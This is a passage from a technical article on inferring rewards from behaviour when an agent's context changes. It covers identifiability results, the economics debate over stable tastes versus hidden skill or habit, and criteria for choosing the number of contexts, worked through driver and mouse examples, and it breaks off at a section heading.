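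Predicting behaviour sometimes requires less than the full reward. In one of their tests, a wind that the agent could not influence pushed it around a grid, so the reward could not be recovered. But any reward that fitted expert behaviour under four wind patterns also produced the best behaviour under other patterns. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity changes independently of its decisions, two environments were again not enough to determine the reward. Supplying the three quantities that the firm's profit depends on determined it exactly.

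All this help comes from the equals sign in the equation, which assumes that both environments share one reward. If the reward may change with the environment, the equation splits into two unconnected formulas, each with its own free value function, and log π₁ and log π₂ are valid rewards for the two cages whatever the mouse does. Suppose the mouse sets out for the port 71% of the time without the trapdoor and 99% of the time with it. An analyst who assumes a shared reward can rule out "pleasant port", which predicts 64% with the trapdoor. If the reward may change, the analyst can keep that explanation by concluding that the trapdoor made the port about nine times as attractive.

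Behaviour can rule out a shared reward, but it cannot rule out a reward that changes between contexts without restriction, because such a reward always satisfies its equations. If two versions of the 127-node labyrinth pass the rank test, a shared reward has to satisfy 508 equations, and the unknown values can be chosen to satisfy only 253 of them whatever the behaviour. The other 255 could show that no single reward explains both sets of behaviour.

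An analyst who thinks there are several contexts can still use this test by observing each one under at least two sets of dynamics. For the driver, that means observing late trips and school runs, each with and without roadworks, and assuming that roadworks do not change what the driver wants in either context. If the contexts are latent, the analyst must first recover a policy for each one, which limits how many contexts the method can handle. A failed test would not prove that the reward had changed, because a driver who has not heard about the roadworks would plan with the old map and fail the test even though their goals had not changed.

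## Is it the reward that changes, or something else?

Out-of-date information is one of several things that can change an agent's behaviour between situations without changing what it wants. The table lists the main ones that could explain why the driver takes the fast road on 90% of late trips and 10% of school runs.

| Explanation | What happens on school runs | Evidence that would support it |
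| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed reward | The driver stops caring about time | Even a large time saving does not tempt the driver |
| One reward, fuller state | The driver always wants a quick trip and unhurt passengers, and now has a passenger | A safer child seat brings the driver back to the fast road |
| Changed belief | The driver expects a jam at that hour | A live report of clear traffic changes the choice |
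| Changed skill or attention | The driver can't manage the difficult merge while a child is talking | A quiet child or some practice changes the choice |
| Habit | The driver took the safe road on the first school run and kept doing so | A week with the safe road closed changes later choices |
| Error | The driver means to take the fast road and turns off too early | The driver turns back on noticing |

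The route choices alone are consistent with every row. Suppose the driver values each minute saved at 0.2 and expects the fast road to save 11 minutes, which gives the late-trip gap of 2.20. Because the choice depends only on the product of these two numbers, a fall in the gap to 1.10 one morning could mean that the driver expects to save half as many minutes or cares half as much about each one.

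### One reward on a larger state

The explanation with a fuller state is always available. Let z be the context, r_z the reward it selects, P(s′ | s, a) the transition probabilities, and Λ(z′ | z, s) the probability that context z′ comes next. Treat the pair (s, z) as a single state and define one reward on it:

R((s, z), a) = r_z(s, a)

The probability of moving from (s, z) to (s′, z′) is P(s′ | s, a) Λ(z′ | z, s), so the Q function for this single reward is

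Q((s, z), a) = r_z(s, a) + γ · E[Σ Λ(z′ | z, s) V(s′, z′)]

where the sum runs over z′ and E averages over s′. An agent with K rewards who foresees its own switches solves exactly the same equation. With γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so the two agents have the same Q-values, the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of demonstrations. The construction also works in reverse, since any reward on the pairs splits into one reward for each z. Counting parameters doesn't favour either description. For the mouse labyrinth with two contexts, both need 2 × 508 = 1,016 numbers.

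Models in which the agent plans as if the current context will last forever can also be rewritten with a single reward on the larger state. In the rewritten model, the agent falsely believes that z stays fixed.

The equivalence holds for any context variable z, even the phase of the moon, so the number of reward functions can't distinguish an agent with one value from an agent with many. The remaining dispute is about how the agent relates to z. The agent may care about z, meaning it would give something up to be in one context instead of another. It may only track z, using it as information and planning for its changes, as a driver does with rush hour. Or it may merely undergo z, as when tiredness changes a driver's choices without being part of the driver's plans.

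These relations can show up in behaviour when the agent's actions affect z. Suppose we add 5 to every reward a mouse receives while thirsty. If the mouse plans for each context separately, its behaviour doesn't change. If it plans over state-context pairs and can stay thirsty by not drinking, thirst is now worth an extra 5 per step, or 50 in total at γ = 0.9, so the mouse has a strong reason to avoid the water port. A real mouse's drinking therefore gives information about how it values thirst relative to its absence, which a list of separate rewards omits. Foresight is also observable, because a mouse that tracks its thirst will drink before a long period without water even if it is not thirsty yet.

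### The case for stable tastes

Economists have argued about a similar question for decades. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. On their account, households combine market goods with time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as the appreciation of music.

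People who listen to a lot of music usually come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to growing skill rather than a change of taste. If an hour yields one unit of appreciation for a novice and two for a practised listener, the practised listener needs half as much time for each unit, and people consume more of something when it takes less time to get.

They explain heroin by the opposite process, in which use reduces the capacity for euphoria. Suppose the dose needed for one unit of euphoria doubles and the user, whose demand responds little to price, settles for 20% less euphoria. Heroin use then rises by 60%, since 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. An analyst who saw only the purchases would infer a growing taste for heroin. The theory also predicts that taxes reduce consumption less for harmful addictions than for beneficial ones such as music.

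Habit can be explained in a similar way. Suppose looking for the cheapest seller costs C, the item costs p, and the chosen seller's price rises by a fraction δ with each purchase. The cheapest plan is to search once every √(2C/(δp)) purchases. With C = 5, p = 10 and δ = 1%, the buyer buys from the same shop ten times in a row without being attached to it.

Skill is often as hidden as taste, which weakens Stigler and Becker's argument. They complain of the "endless degrees of freedom" that changing tastes allow, but an unmeasured stock of skill allows nearly as many. By the equivalence above, a fixed utility that depends on skill is also a utility that changes with skill. They mention that the music lover's marginal utility from an hour of listening can be described as having risen. They defend the stable version as more useful, because it makes the analyst look for a cause and because theorems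 about prices then constrain the answer. This defence is good when the analyst measures the cause. A fixed reward that depends on thirst helps explain a mouse's behaviour if the recorded time since its last drink predicts what it does, but explains very little if "thirst" is a label inferred from the same movements.

### Hidden differences and the effects of past choices

Habit raises a further difficulty because it makes past choices a cause of later ones. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) studies a general version of this problem. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. This may be because unemployment changed their preferences, prices or constraints, which Heckman calls true state dependence, or because they were already prone to unemployment for reasons missing from the data, which he calls heterogeneity.

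Heckman illustrates the possibilities with people who repeatedly draw balls from their own urns, where a red ball means that the event happens. If the urns start with different mixtures and never change, past draws predict later ones only because they reveal the mixture. This is how a mixture model treats a driver's trips. If drawing a red ball adds more red balls, the past has a real effect, as in habit. In a third case, someone replaces part of each urn's contents at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. Past draws still predict later ones, but less and less over time. Heckman identifies this case with the latent Markov model, in which a hidden state changes by chance. HIQL's chain of contexts belongs to the same family.

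Short records can fit these explanations equally well. With two junctions per trip, a driver with hidden contexts who takes the preferred road 90% of the time repeats the first choice 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. So does a driver with no contexts who picks the first road at random and repeats it out of habit 82% of the time. An experimenter could separate them by tossing a coin to choose the driver's road at the first junction. The driver with contexts would then match the coin at the second junction 50% of the time, and the driver with the habit 82% of the time, if a forced choice builds habit as a free one does.

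Heckman had no such experiment, so he modelled both causes at once. His data included 198 married American women aged 45 to 59 in 1968. Over three years, 165 of them worked either every year or not at all. The estimated effect of recent work on current work fell from 1.46 to 0.136 when he allowed for lasting hidden differences between the women. The model without hidden differences predicted that about two women would work in all of the next three years, but 76 did.

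The small remaining effect is uncertain. Heckman found some evidence of it among the older women, though he concedes that the inference is not strong unless he assumes that the hidden differences have a constant variance. He found none among women aged 30 to 44. Even a definite effect would not settle whether work had changed what the women wanted, what they could earn or what it cost them to take a job. The result also depends on the assumed form of the hidden differences. Differences that fade slowly, with a correlation of about 0.92 after one year and 0.85 after two, fit his data better than the permanent differences that earlier work had assumed. Both problems also arise in switching models. A model with hidden contexts but no habit will attribute the effects of habit to changes of context, and a model with habit but no hidden contexts will attribute the effects of context to habit.

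### Goals and decision procedures

Experiments on beliefs and habits help only if the analyst knows roughly how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which can be any rule, biased or not, that turns a reward into a policy. Every reward is then compatible with every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always return the observed policy.

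The table shows five pairs that produce the driver's behaviour exactly. In the first four, the driver follows the Boltzmann formula, but β may be negative, in which case the driver tends to choose the worse option.

| Gap in favour of the fast road, late | Gap, child aboard | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +2.20 | −2.20 | β = 1 always |
| +2.20 | +2.20 | β = 1 when late, β = −1 with a child |
| −2.20 | −2.20 | β = −1 when late, β = 1 with a child |
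| −2.20 | +2.20 | β = −1 always |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the fast road 90% of the time when late and 10% with a child, whatever the reward |

Switching models correspond to the top row. They use the same planner in every context, so they attribute any difference in behaviour to a difference in reward. A model that fixed the reward and let the planner switch would fit this driver's behaviour equally well, but it would describe the driver as having a single goal and making mistakes in one situation.

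Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out negative values of β, even if those values seem contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's own. The pair in the bottom row can be produced from the policy with a few extra instructions, so its complexity is close to the minimum. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so the fourth row is about as simple as the first.

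They also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. This argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest program. But the objection about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture, and observing the person in more environments does not remove it.

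People still judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational they are. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. Requiring β to be positive and the same in every context is one such assumption, and it leaves only the top row. This assumption is plausible for many choices, but it is wrong for a driver who becomes careless with a child aboard.

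### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model of decision-making does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. A decision model is robust to an error only if the inferred reward stays close to the true one, whatever the true reward is.

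No continuous decision model, including Boltzmann choice, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. One reason is that weak opposite preferences lead to almost the same choices. A driver who values the fast road 0.02 more than the alternative takes it 50.5% of the time, and one who values it 0.02 less takes it 49.5% of the time. Fixing the overall size of the reward does not help, because potential shaping can make up nearly all of that size without affecting choices.

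Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor γ differs from the agent's by any amount, however small, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more, which is close to having no relation between them. Suppose the mouse that chooses the port over the nest 71% of the time has a true γ of 0.90, and the analyst assumes 0.91. The analyst can fit the behaviour perfectly with any values for the two places, such as 0 for the nest and 1,000 for the port, but the resulting shaping cancels out only at γ = 0.91. Planning on the fitted reward with γ = 0.90 subtracts 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from every choice of the port, so the resulting policy almost never goes there. With a value of 10 for the port, the same error would lower its share only from 71% to 69%.

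The theorem describes a worst case, and the error in practice depends on which reward the fitting method picks. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the allowed rewards might exclude the bad cases, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction. The risk grows with γ. At 0.99, the value Zhu and colleagues used for the labyrinth, a place can be worth roughly 100 times the reward for one step, so an error of 0.01 in γ could shift the inferred reward by as much as the reward itself.

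Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities. An error in β is harmless by their measure, because it only rescales the reward. But if a driver is careless only with a child aboard, no single rescaling corrects both contexts. Similarly, if a driver looks less far ahead when late, a model with one γ for all trips can only account for the impatience with a different reward.

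Hidden contexts also make it harder to learn the environment. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, study recorded decisions by an expert who could see a context that the records leave out. The context may influence the expert's action, what happens next and the reward. A doctor may choose a treatment because of a warning sign that nobody wrote down, for example, and the same sign affects whether the patient recovers. The transition probabilities estimated from such data are

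p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_z p(s′ | s, z, a) · p(z | s, a)

and the last factor depends on the contexts in which the expert chose each action.

Suppose the fast road jams on 10% of late trips and 60% of school runs, because school runs fall in the rush hour. The two kinds of trip are equally common, so a driver who always took the fast road would meet jams on 35% of trips. But 90% of the recorded trips on that road were late ones, so the records show jams on 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% of them. An IRL method that applies the 15% to school runs can explain why the driver avoids the fast road only by inferring a strong preference for the safe one, and so attributes a change in traffic to a change in values.

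Venkatesh and Malikopoulos correct the estimated rewards by using other recorded variables as proxies for the hidden context. This requires the proxies to vary enough with the context for a certain matrix to be invertible. Their transition model remains an average over the expert's contexts. Their data also include the rewards received, which are never available in IRL. The correction therefore does not carry over directly to demonstrations.

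### Which differences count as values?

Suppose the analyst has established that the driver chooses differently with a child aboard, and has accounted correctly for the traffic. It is still unclear whether to treat the difference as something the driver values or as a distortion to correct. Economists have studied this question using the idea of frames. In a 2008 paper on choice with frames, Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein describe a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame, a feature of the situation that affects the choice but should not matter to a rational assessment of the options. The order of items on a list is a typical frame, and the social security digits are another.

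Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) uses the same division to define welfare without assuming that people maximise a utility function. Roughly, option x is better for someone than option y if they never choose y when x is available, under any frame. The rule does not rank options when the choice between them reverses from one frame to another.

The result for the driver depends on whether the analyst treats the child's presence as a frame or as part of the options. If it is a frame, the driver chooses the fast road under one frame and the safe road under another, and the rule cannot rank the two roads. If it is part of the options, "the fast road with a child" and "the fast road alone" are different options, so the choices never conflict and both preferences count. The driver's recorded choices are the same either way. Most people would say that a child's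 safety is a proper reason to choose differently and that the order of a list isn't, but they know this from their views about reasons, not from the choices.

Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices when other evidence, for example about attention, suggests that the person misunderstood the options. This helps with clear mistakes, such as a driver misreading a sign, but in hard cases the analyst must still decide what counts as misunderstanding. Someone who buys more food when hungry may be misjudging next week's appetite or may simply want more food.

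How much the answer matters depends on what the analyst will do with the reward. A car needs to separate its driver's values from mistakes if it will make new decisions, but not if it only imitates the driver. The distracted driver takes the safe road on 70% of school runs. If the other 30% reflect a weak preference, the safe road is better by 0.85. If they are slips, it may be better by 2.20. Now suppose the safe road has a new toll worth 1.5. Paying it loses 0.65 if the preference is weak, and refusing loses 0.70 if the preference is strong. Under the worst-case rule that Lazzati and Metelli propose, the car should pay, by a margin of 0.05, though the driver may not want it to.

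## How many contexts could any method tell apart?

To compare what a driver wants on school runs with what the same driver wants when late, an analyst has to know how the driver behaves in each context. If nobody labelled the trips by context, learning this can be impossible with any algorithm. The number of contexts that any method can tell apart depends on how many choices each trip contains, because only choices from the same trip are known to share a context.

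The table compares the driver from the earlier examples with three imaginary ones. It gives the chance that each driver takes the fast road at every junction, for trips of one to four junctions.

| Driver | 1 junction | 2 junctions | 3 junctions | 4 junctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One context: 50% fast | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| The true driver: 90% fast on half of trips, 10% on the other half | 50% | 41% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
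| 99.0% fast on 40% of trips, 17.3% on the other 60% | 50% | 41% | 39.1% | 38.5% |
| 99.0%, 50% and 1.0% fast, on a third of trips each | 50% | 41% | 36.5% | 34.1% |

The chances of all the other patterns follow from these numbers. For example, the chance of a fast choice followed by a safe one is 50% − 41% = 9%. So if two drivers have the same numbers up to some column, we can't tell them apart from trips of that length, however many we observe.

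As in the earlier example, two junctions per trip are enough to reject a single context, but not to identify the contexts. The driver in the third row also fits the two-junction data perfectly, with reward gaps of +4.58 and −1.56 instead of ±2.20. That driver strongly prefers speed on a minority of trips and mildly prefers safety on the rest. Any share for the faster context between 39% and 61% fits equally well if the probabilities are adjusted to match. Three junctions per trip distinguish this driver from the true one, but they don't distinguish the true driver from the one with three contexts.

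### Three choices for two contexts

With K contexts, there are K probabilities and K − 1 free shares, so there are 2K − 1 unknowns. A trip of n identical junctions supplies n independent numbers, so n must be at least 2K − 1. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that 2K − 1 observations per group are always enough, for any kind of observation, and that with 2K − 2 there is always some mixture of K components that the data cannot determine. The condition was already known for repeated two-way choices, and *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2006) credits it to work by Blischke in 1964.

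This rule assumes that the analyst knows there are at most K contexts. Confirming that there are only K takes one more choice. *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (2020) gives 2K as the minimum, even with exact statistics. The driver shows why. Let p be the chance of taking the fast road on a given trip. With four junctions per trip, the analyst can work out the average over trips of

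(p − 0.9)² (p − 0.1)²

because multiplying this out gives powers of p no higher than p⁴, and the average of p⁴ is the chance of four fast choices in a row. The expression is never negative, so its average is zero only if every trip has p equal to 0.9 or 0.1. For the driver with three contexts it is 0.0128. An analyst with the five-junction trips of earlier examples could therefore recover three contexts if told that there were no more than three, but could confirm only two.

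These limits assume unlimited trips, and the number needed in practice depends heavily on how different the contexts are. After a hundred trips of three junctions, the true driver's contexts would typically be about 300 times more probable than the pair in the third row. If the true probabilities were 60% and 40%, the corresponding rival would be 62% on 40% of trips and 42% on the rest, and it would take about a million trips to reject it as firmly. More contexts also require more trips. The algorithm in *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem* improves on earlier ones, but the number of samples it needs still grows exponentially with K, and it also grows with the inverse square of the rarest context's share.

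### Richer choices

A mouse in a labyrinth can choose among four moves, so each choice carries more information than a driver's. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) show in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* that (2K − 1)/(k − 1) choices are enough to identify K contexts if every set of k contexts has linearly independent choice probabilities. This means that no context's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others' in the set. Four moves usually allow k = 4, so three visits to the same node would identify five contexts, while a two-way choice would require nine visits.

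Choices at different places help even more. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) prove that when each choice has its own probabilities in each context, 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 choices between two options are normally enough to tell K contexts apart, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For eight contexts that is 7 choices, compared with 15 when all the choices are alike.

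Their proof sorts the choices into three bundles and treats each bundle as one choice with many outcomes. Seven two-way choices make bundles of three, three and one, with eight, eight and two possible outcomes. Joseph Kruskal's theorem guarantees a unique solution if the numbers of contexts that each bundle can keep linearly independent add up to at least 2K + 2. The sum is 8 + 8 + 2 = 18, which is exactly enough for K = 8.

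"Normally" here refers to generic identifiability, which Allman and colleagues prove. It means that the exceptions would have zero probability if someone drew the choice probabilities at random. One exception is a pair of contexts with identical behaviour, whose shares can vary freely as long as their sum stays the same. Another is a driver who has the same preference at every junction. With four such contexts, the formula gives five choices, but the analyst needs seven under the 2K − 1 rule. Reward models describe behaviour at many places with a few weights, so they do not draw probabilities at random, and an analyst can't assume that the exceptions are irrelevant. Models that fix the contexts' shares in advance raise a similar concern, but Allman and colleagues found that generic identifiability still holds for them.

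Counting parameters isn't a safe substitute for such a proof. Allman and colleagues cite an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three contexts and four two-way choices. The model has 14 parameters and the data provide 15 independent numbers, yet infinitely many sets of parameter values produce the same 15 numbers.

### Contexts that change along the way

When the context can switch within a demonstration, the number of choices needed depends on consecutive stretches. Allman and colleagues treat the hidden Markov model, in which each observation depends only on the current context. If there are m possible observations, then 2k + 1 consecutive ones are normally enough for K contexts whenever

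C(k + m − 1, m − 1) ≥ K

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For two-way choices this gives 2K − 1 again. For four-way choices, three in a row are enough for four contexts, and five in a row for ten. A single long recording contains many such stretches, so an animal watched for hours can supply what a driver would have to supply over many trips.

However, the driver's context at each junction must depend on the one before. Otherwise, each choice is an independent draw from the same distribution, and a driver with two equally common contexts behaves exactly like an indifferent driver on trips of any length. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the labyrinth models, because a mouse's next position depends on its current position as well as its context. In 2009, Allman and colleagues knew of no identifiability results for that class of model. They also assume throughout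 that the number of contexts is known.

### Varying what is at stake

Econometricians study a problem closer to IRL, in which each person has a hidden type and makes a series of choices that affect their later situation. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that three periods of data can be enough to tell many types apart. This requires that the observed circumstances take at least as many values as there are types, and that the types respond to those circumstances in sufficiently different ways.

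Suppose a driver has three contexts, and some junctions offer a small time saving while others offer a large one. Each context is then a point whose coordinates are the chances of a fast choice at small-saving and large-saving junctions. The condition in the 2006 version amounts to requiring that the three points do not lie on one line. Contexts at (10%, 10%), (50%, 50%) and (90%, 90%) do not meet the condition, because the middle one behaves like an even mix of the other two. Replacing it with (30%, 80%), where the driver cares about large savings but not small ones, satisfies the condition. An experimenter who wants to find hidden contexts should therefore vary the stakes, not just record more trips.

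Longer records let a method tell more contexts apart. With two kinds of junction, Kasahara and Shimotsu can guarantee separating at most three types from three periods and six from five. Knowing circumstances that never change within a record does not help. For example, an analyst who knows the driver's sex still needs 2K − 1 choices to separate K hidden contexts among drivers of that sex.

Kasahara and Shimotsu also allow for habit by using only records in which the choice and circumstances are the same in every odd-numbered period. Given the type, the even-numbered periods are then independent of one another, so the earlier argument applies to them. This method needs at least six periods, and it works only if each period depends directly on just the one before it, in a way that stays constant over time.

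All these results recover the choice probabilities in each context, but not the rewards. Because of potential shaping, the rewards remain as ambiguous as they would be if the contexts were labeled.

### A minimum number of contexts

Even when the analyst can't recover the contexts, the data can show that there are at least a certain number. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2013), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of the Number of Components in Multivariate Mixtures*, get this minimum from the table of joint probabilities for two choices. For the driver with two junctions per trip it is

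| | Second choice fast | Second choice safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice fast | 41% | 9% |
| First choice safe | 9% | 41% |

If there were only one context, the first choice would not help to predict the second, so each row would be a multiple of the other. In general, the table is a sum of one such table per context, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) can't exceed the number of contexts. This table has rank 2, so the driver has at least two contexts. This conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about rewards or rationality.

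A two-by-two table can't have a rank above 2, so a driver with ten contexts would get the same answer. Larger tables can reveal more contexts. For example, grouping the choices on a four-junction trip into two pairs gives a four-by-four table. But if a driver has the same preference at every junction, "fast then safe" is always as likely as "safe then fast", so the rank can't exceed 3. The rank can also be lower than the true number of contexts, because it is the smallest number that could produce the table if probabilities could be negative. Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that such a shortfall has zero probability if the choice probabilities are drawn at random and the table is large enough.

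Sampling noise gives almost any estimated table the maximum rank, so they test whether the true rank could be 0, then 1, and so on, and stop at the first value the data do not reject. A finer table can reveal more contexts but has noisier entries. They suggest using one more row than the largest number of contexts the analyst wants to allow.

The minimum is an empirical finding only if the driver's choices are independent once the context is given. The earlier driver who has no contexts, but repeats the first choice 82% of the time out of habit, produces the same table. A third junction separates the two drivers slightly: the one with the habit takes the fast road all three times on 33.6% of trips, and the one with contexts does so on 36.5%. But a habit that reached back two junctions could reproduce the three-junction data too. So evidence for several contexts always depends on assuming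 some limit on how far back past choices can influence later ones.

### Choices without probabilities

Economists have met the same problem in a setting without randomness. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) considers someone who picks one option from every possible menu drawn from N options. A single preference ordering explains all the picks only if an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from every smaller menu that contains it. When this fails, the analyst can use several orderings and require only that each pick be the best option on its menu under at least one of them.

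N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain the person's choices. We start with any option b that the person does not pick from the full menu, and for each other option we write an ordering that puts it first and b second. If the person picks something other than b, the ordering with that option first explains the choice. If the person picks b, some option must be missing from the menu, and the ordering that puts the missing option first explains the choice, because b is the best option left.

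Suppose a driver picks the safe road when the fast, safe and scenic roads are all open, the scenic road when the fast one is closed, and the fast road when either of the others is closed. Two preference orderings explain these seemingly erratic choices: safe over fast over scenic, and scenic over fast over safe. Two orderings can explain every possible pattern of choice among three roads. The claim that a driver with three options has two sets of preferences therefore isn't empirical, because no pattern of choices could contradict it.

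Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and nine orderings are enough to explain any set of picks from those menus, even random ones. Fewer orderings would be informative, because Kalai and colleagues prove that the proportion of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 tends to zero as the number of options, N, grows. Their bound puts it below 0.2% for 20 options. If two or three orderings explain a person's choices from 20 options, that is strong evidence of structure.

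Even a small number of orderings may not match the number of things the person cares about. Kalai and colleagues analyse someone who always takes the second-best option, such as a guest who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake. The rule is simple, but explaining it for N options takes log₂ N orderings, rounded up, so three for eight slices. Explaining a voter who always picks the median candidate takes nearly N. They suggest that this voter might be better described as balancing two opposed motives in every choice. Models in which only one reward is active at a time can't represent that compromise, but a blend of goal maps like the one in dynamic IRL could.

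Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting orderings is crude. In one of their examples, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two orderings explain this, and they are convincing mainly because it is easy to describe when each one applies, as frog's legs might be a sign of a good kitchen. The method doesn't use the meaning of the options, so it can't distinguish this explanation from two orderings that alternate for no reason. The same is true of rewards that may change at every step, which can reproduce any sequence of choice probabilities.

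### Counting types of shopper

Shopping records cover only a few combinations of prices and income for each household, unlike the ideal data in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. In *How many types are there?*, Crawford and Pendakur (2013) compute bounds on the smallest number of groups into which they can divide consumers so that standard utility theory perfectly explains every purchase within each group.

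The evidence comes from pairs of shoppers who can't have the same preferences. Suppose apples cost 1 and bread costs 2 in one shop, and a shopper spends 6 on three loaves. In another shop the prices are reversed, and a shopper spends 6 on three apples. Each could have bought the other's basket for 3 but didn't. One stable set of preferences cannot produce both choices, which together violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference.

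Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, treats this as a graph-colouring problem. Each shopper is a point, and a line joins every two shoppers whose purchases conflict. The fewest types that remove all these conflicts equals the fewest colours needed so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Full consistency may need more types than this, because standard theory also rules out cycles among three or more purchases, even when no two of them conflict directly.

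Two shoppers with opposite tastes can be assigned the same type if their budgets never bring those tastes into conflict. If everyone had faced the same prices, had different incomes and spent everything, no two purchases would conflict and one type would explain them all. The minimum number of types therefore depends on how much prices varied as well as on how much people differ. More data can raise this minimum but never lower it, so it is only a lower bound on the true number of types.

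A partition that requires perfect consistency also makes no allowance for mistakes. If a shopper picks up the wrong item, that choice can conflict with others and add an extra type, whereas under Boltzmann choice it would only make the data slightly less probable.

Usually more than one grouping with the same number of types removes the conflicts, so evidence other than the purchases is needed to tell which grouping, if any, reflects real differences between people. Cosaert uses cluster analysis to assign people to types and applies the method to Dutch data on labour supply. Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer (2024), in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity*, measure how well people's observable characteristics describe the types.

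## How do methods choose the number of contexts, and can the choice be trusted?

An analyst usually fits models with one, two, three or more rewards and then needs a rule for choosing among them. Likelihood on the fitted data can't be the rule, because a model with K + 1 rewards can always reproduce a model with K rewards, so it can fit at least as well.

### Penalising extra rewards

Two standard rules add a penalty for every free parameter. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

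AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log T

where L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, p is its number of free parameters and T is the number of observations. The analyst picks the K with the lowest value. AIC estimates how well the model will predict new data, while BIC looks for the model that is most likely to be true, as Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) explain in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*.

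The count p needs some care in inverse reinforcement learning. In the mouse labyrinth, potential shaping leaves only 381 free parameters among a reward's 508 entries, so counting all 508 would make the penalty a third too large. The rule that governs the contexts adds more:

| Rule for the context | Parameters besides the rewards | Total for K = 1 | Total for K = 3 | Total for K = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
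| One context per demonstration | K − 1 | 381 | 1,145 | 2,291 |
| Markov chain | K² − 1 | 381 | 1,151 | 2,321 |
| Markov chain that depends on the node | 127K(K − 1) + K − 1 | 381 | 1,907 | 6,101 |

Sheng and colleagues cut the recordings of the ten mice into 238 stretches of 500 steps, or 119,000 steps in total. With this much data, an extra reward function has to raise the average log-likelihood by 0.003 per step to improve the AIC score, and by 0.019 to improve the BIC score.

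AIC and BIC can both miss real contexts when data are scarce. Suppose each trip has five junctions, and at each one a driver takes the fast road with probability 60% on half of all trips and 40% on the other half. Adding a second context to the model raises the log-likelihood by only 0.0074 per trip on average, so selecting the second context would take about 270 trips with AIC and about 920 with BIC.

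BIC finds the right number of components in ordinary mixtures under mild conditions, but nobody has fully established this for hidden Markov models, which include switching models. A third criterion, the integrated completed likelihood, replaces L with the joint likelihood of the data and the most probable sequence of contexts. It favours contexts that overlap little, and in some simulations it selected too few contexts.

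### Scoring new data

An analyst can choose the K with the highest held-out likelihood instead of calculating a penalty. Pohle and colleagues note that this is equivalent to AIC in large samples. In earlier simulations of hidden Markov models, it was no better than BIC at finding an adequate number of states. One reason is that a useless reward barely lowers the held-out score when data are plentiful. On the labyrinth data, a superfluous reward would lower the score by roughly 0.002 per step, so the score can look flat as K rises well past the true number of contexts.

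The score also has to be based on forecasts. A mixture model gives a new trip the probability Σⱼ ρⱼ Pⱼ(ξ), which is the product of its forecasts for each choice given the earlier ones. For example, the driver chooses the fast road 90% of the time when late and 10% with a child aboard. If the two contexts are equally likely, the model gives the first fast choice a probability of 50%. That choice makes a late trip 90% likely, so the model gives a second fast choice a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Continuing this way, five fast choices in a row have a probability of 0.295.

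An analyst might instead look at the whole trip, label it "late", and score it with the late reward alone, which gives 0.9⁵ = 0.590. This doubles the probability and adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the trip's score, but no forecaster could have achieved that gain, because the analyst used the trip's choices to pick the label that was supposed to predict them. With K equally common contexts, labelling after the fact adds at most ln K per label. A model with one label per trip can gain this much only once over the five junctions, while a model that labels every step could gain it at every step.

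### Letting the data open new contexts

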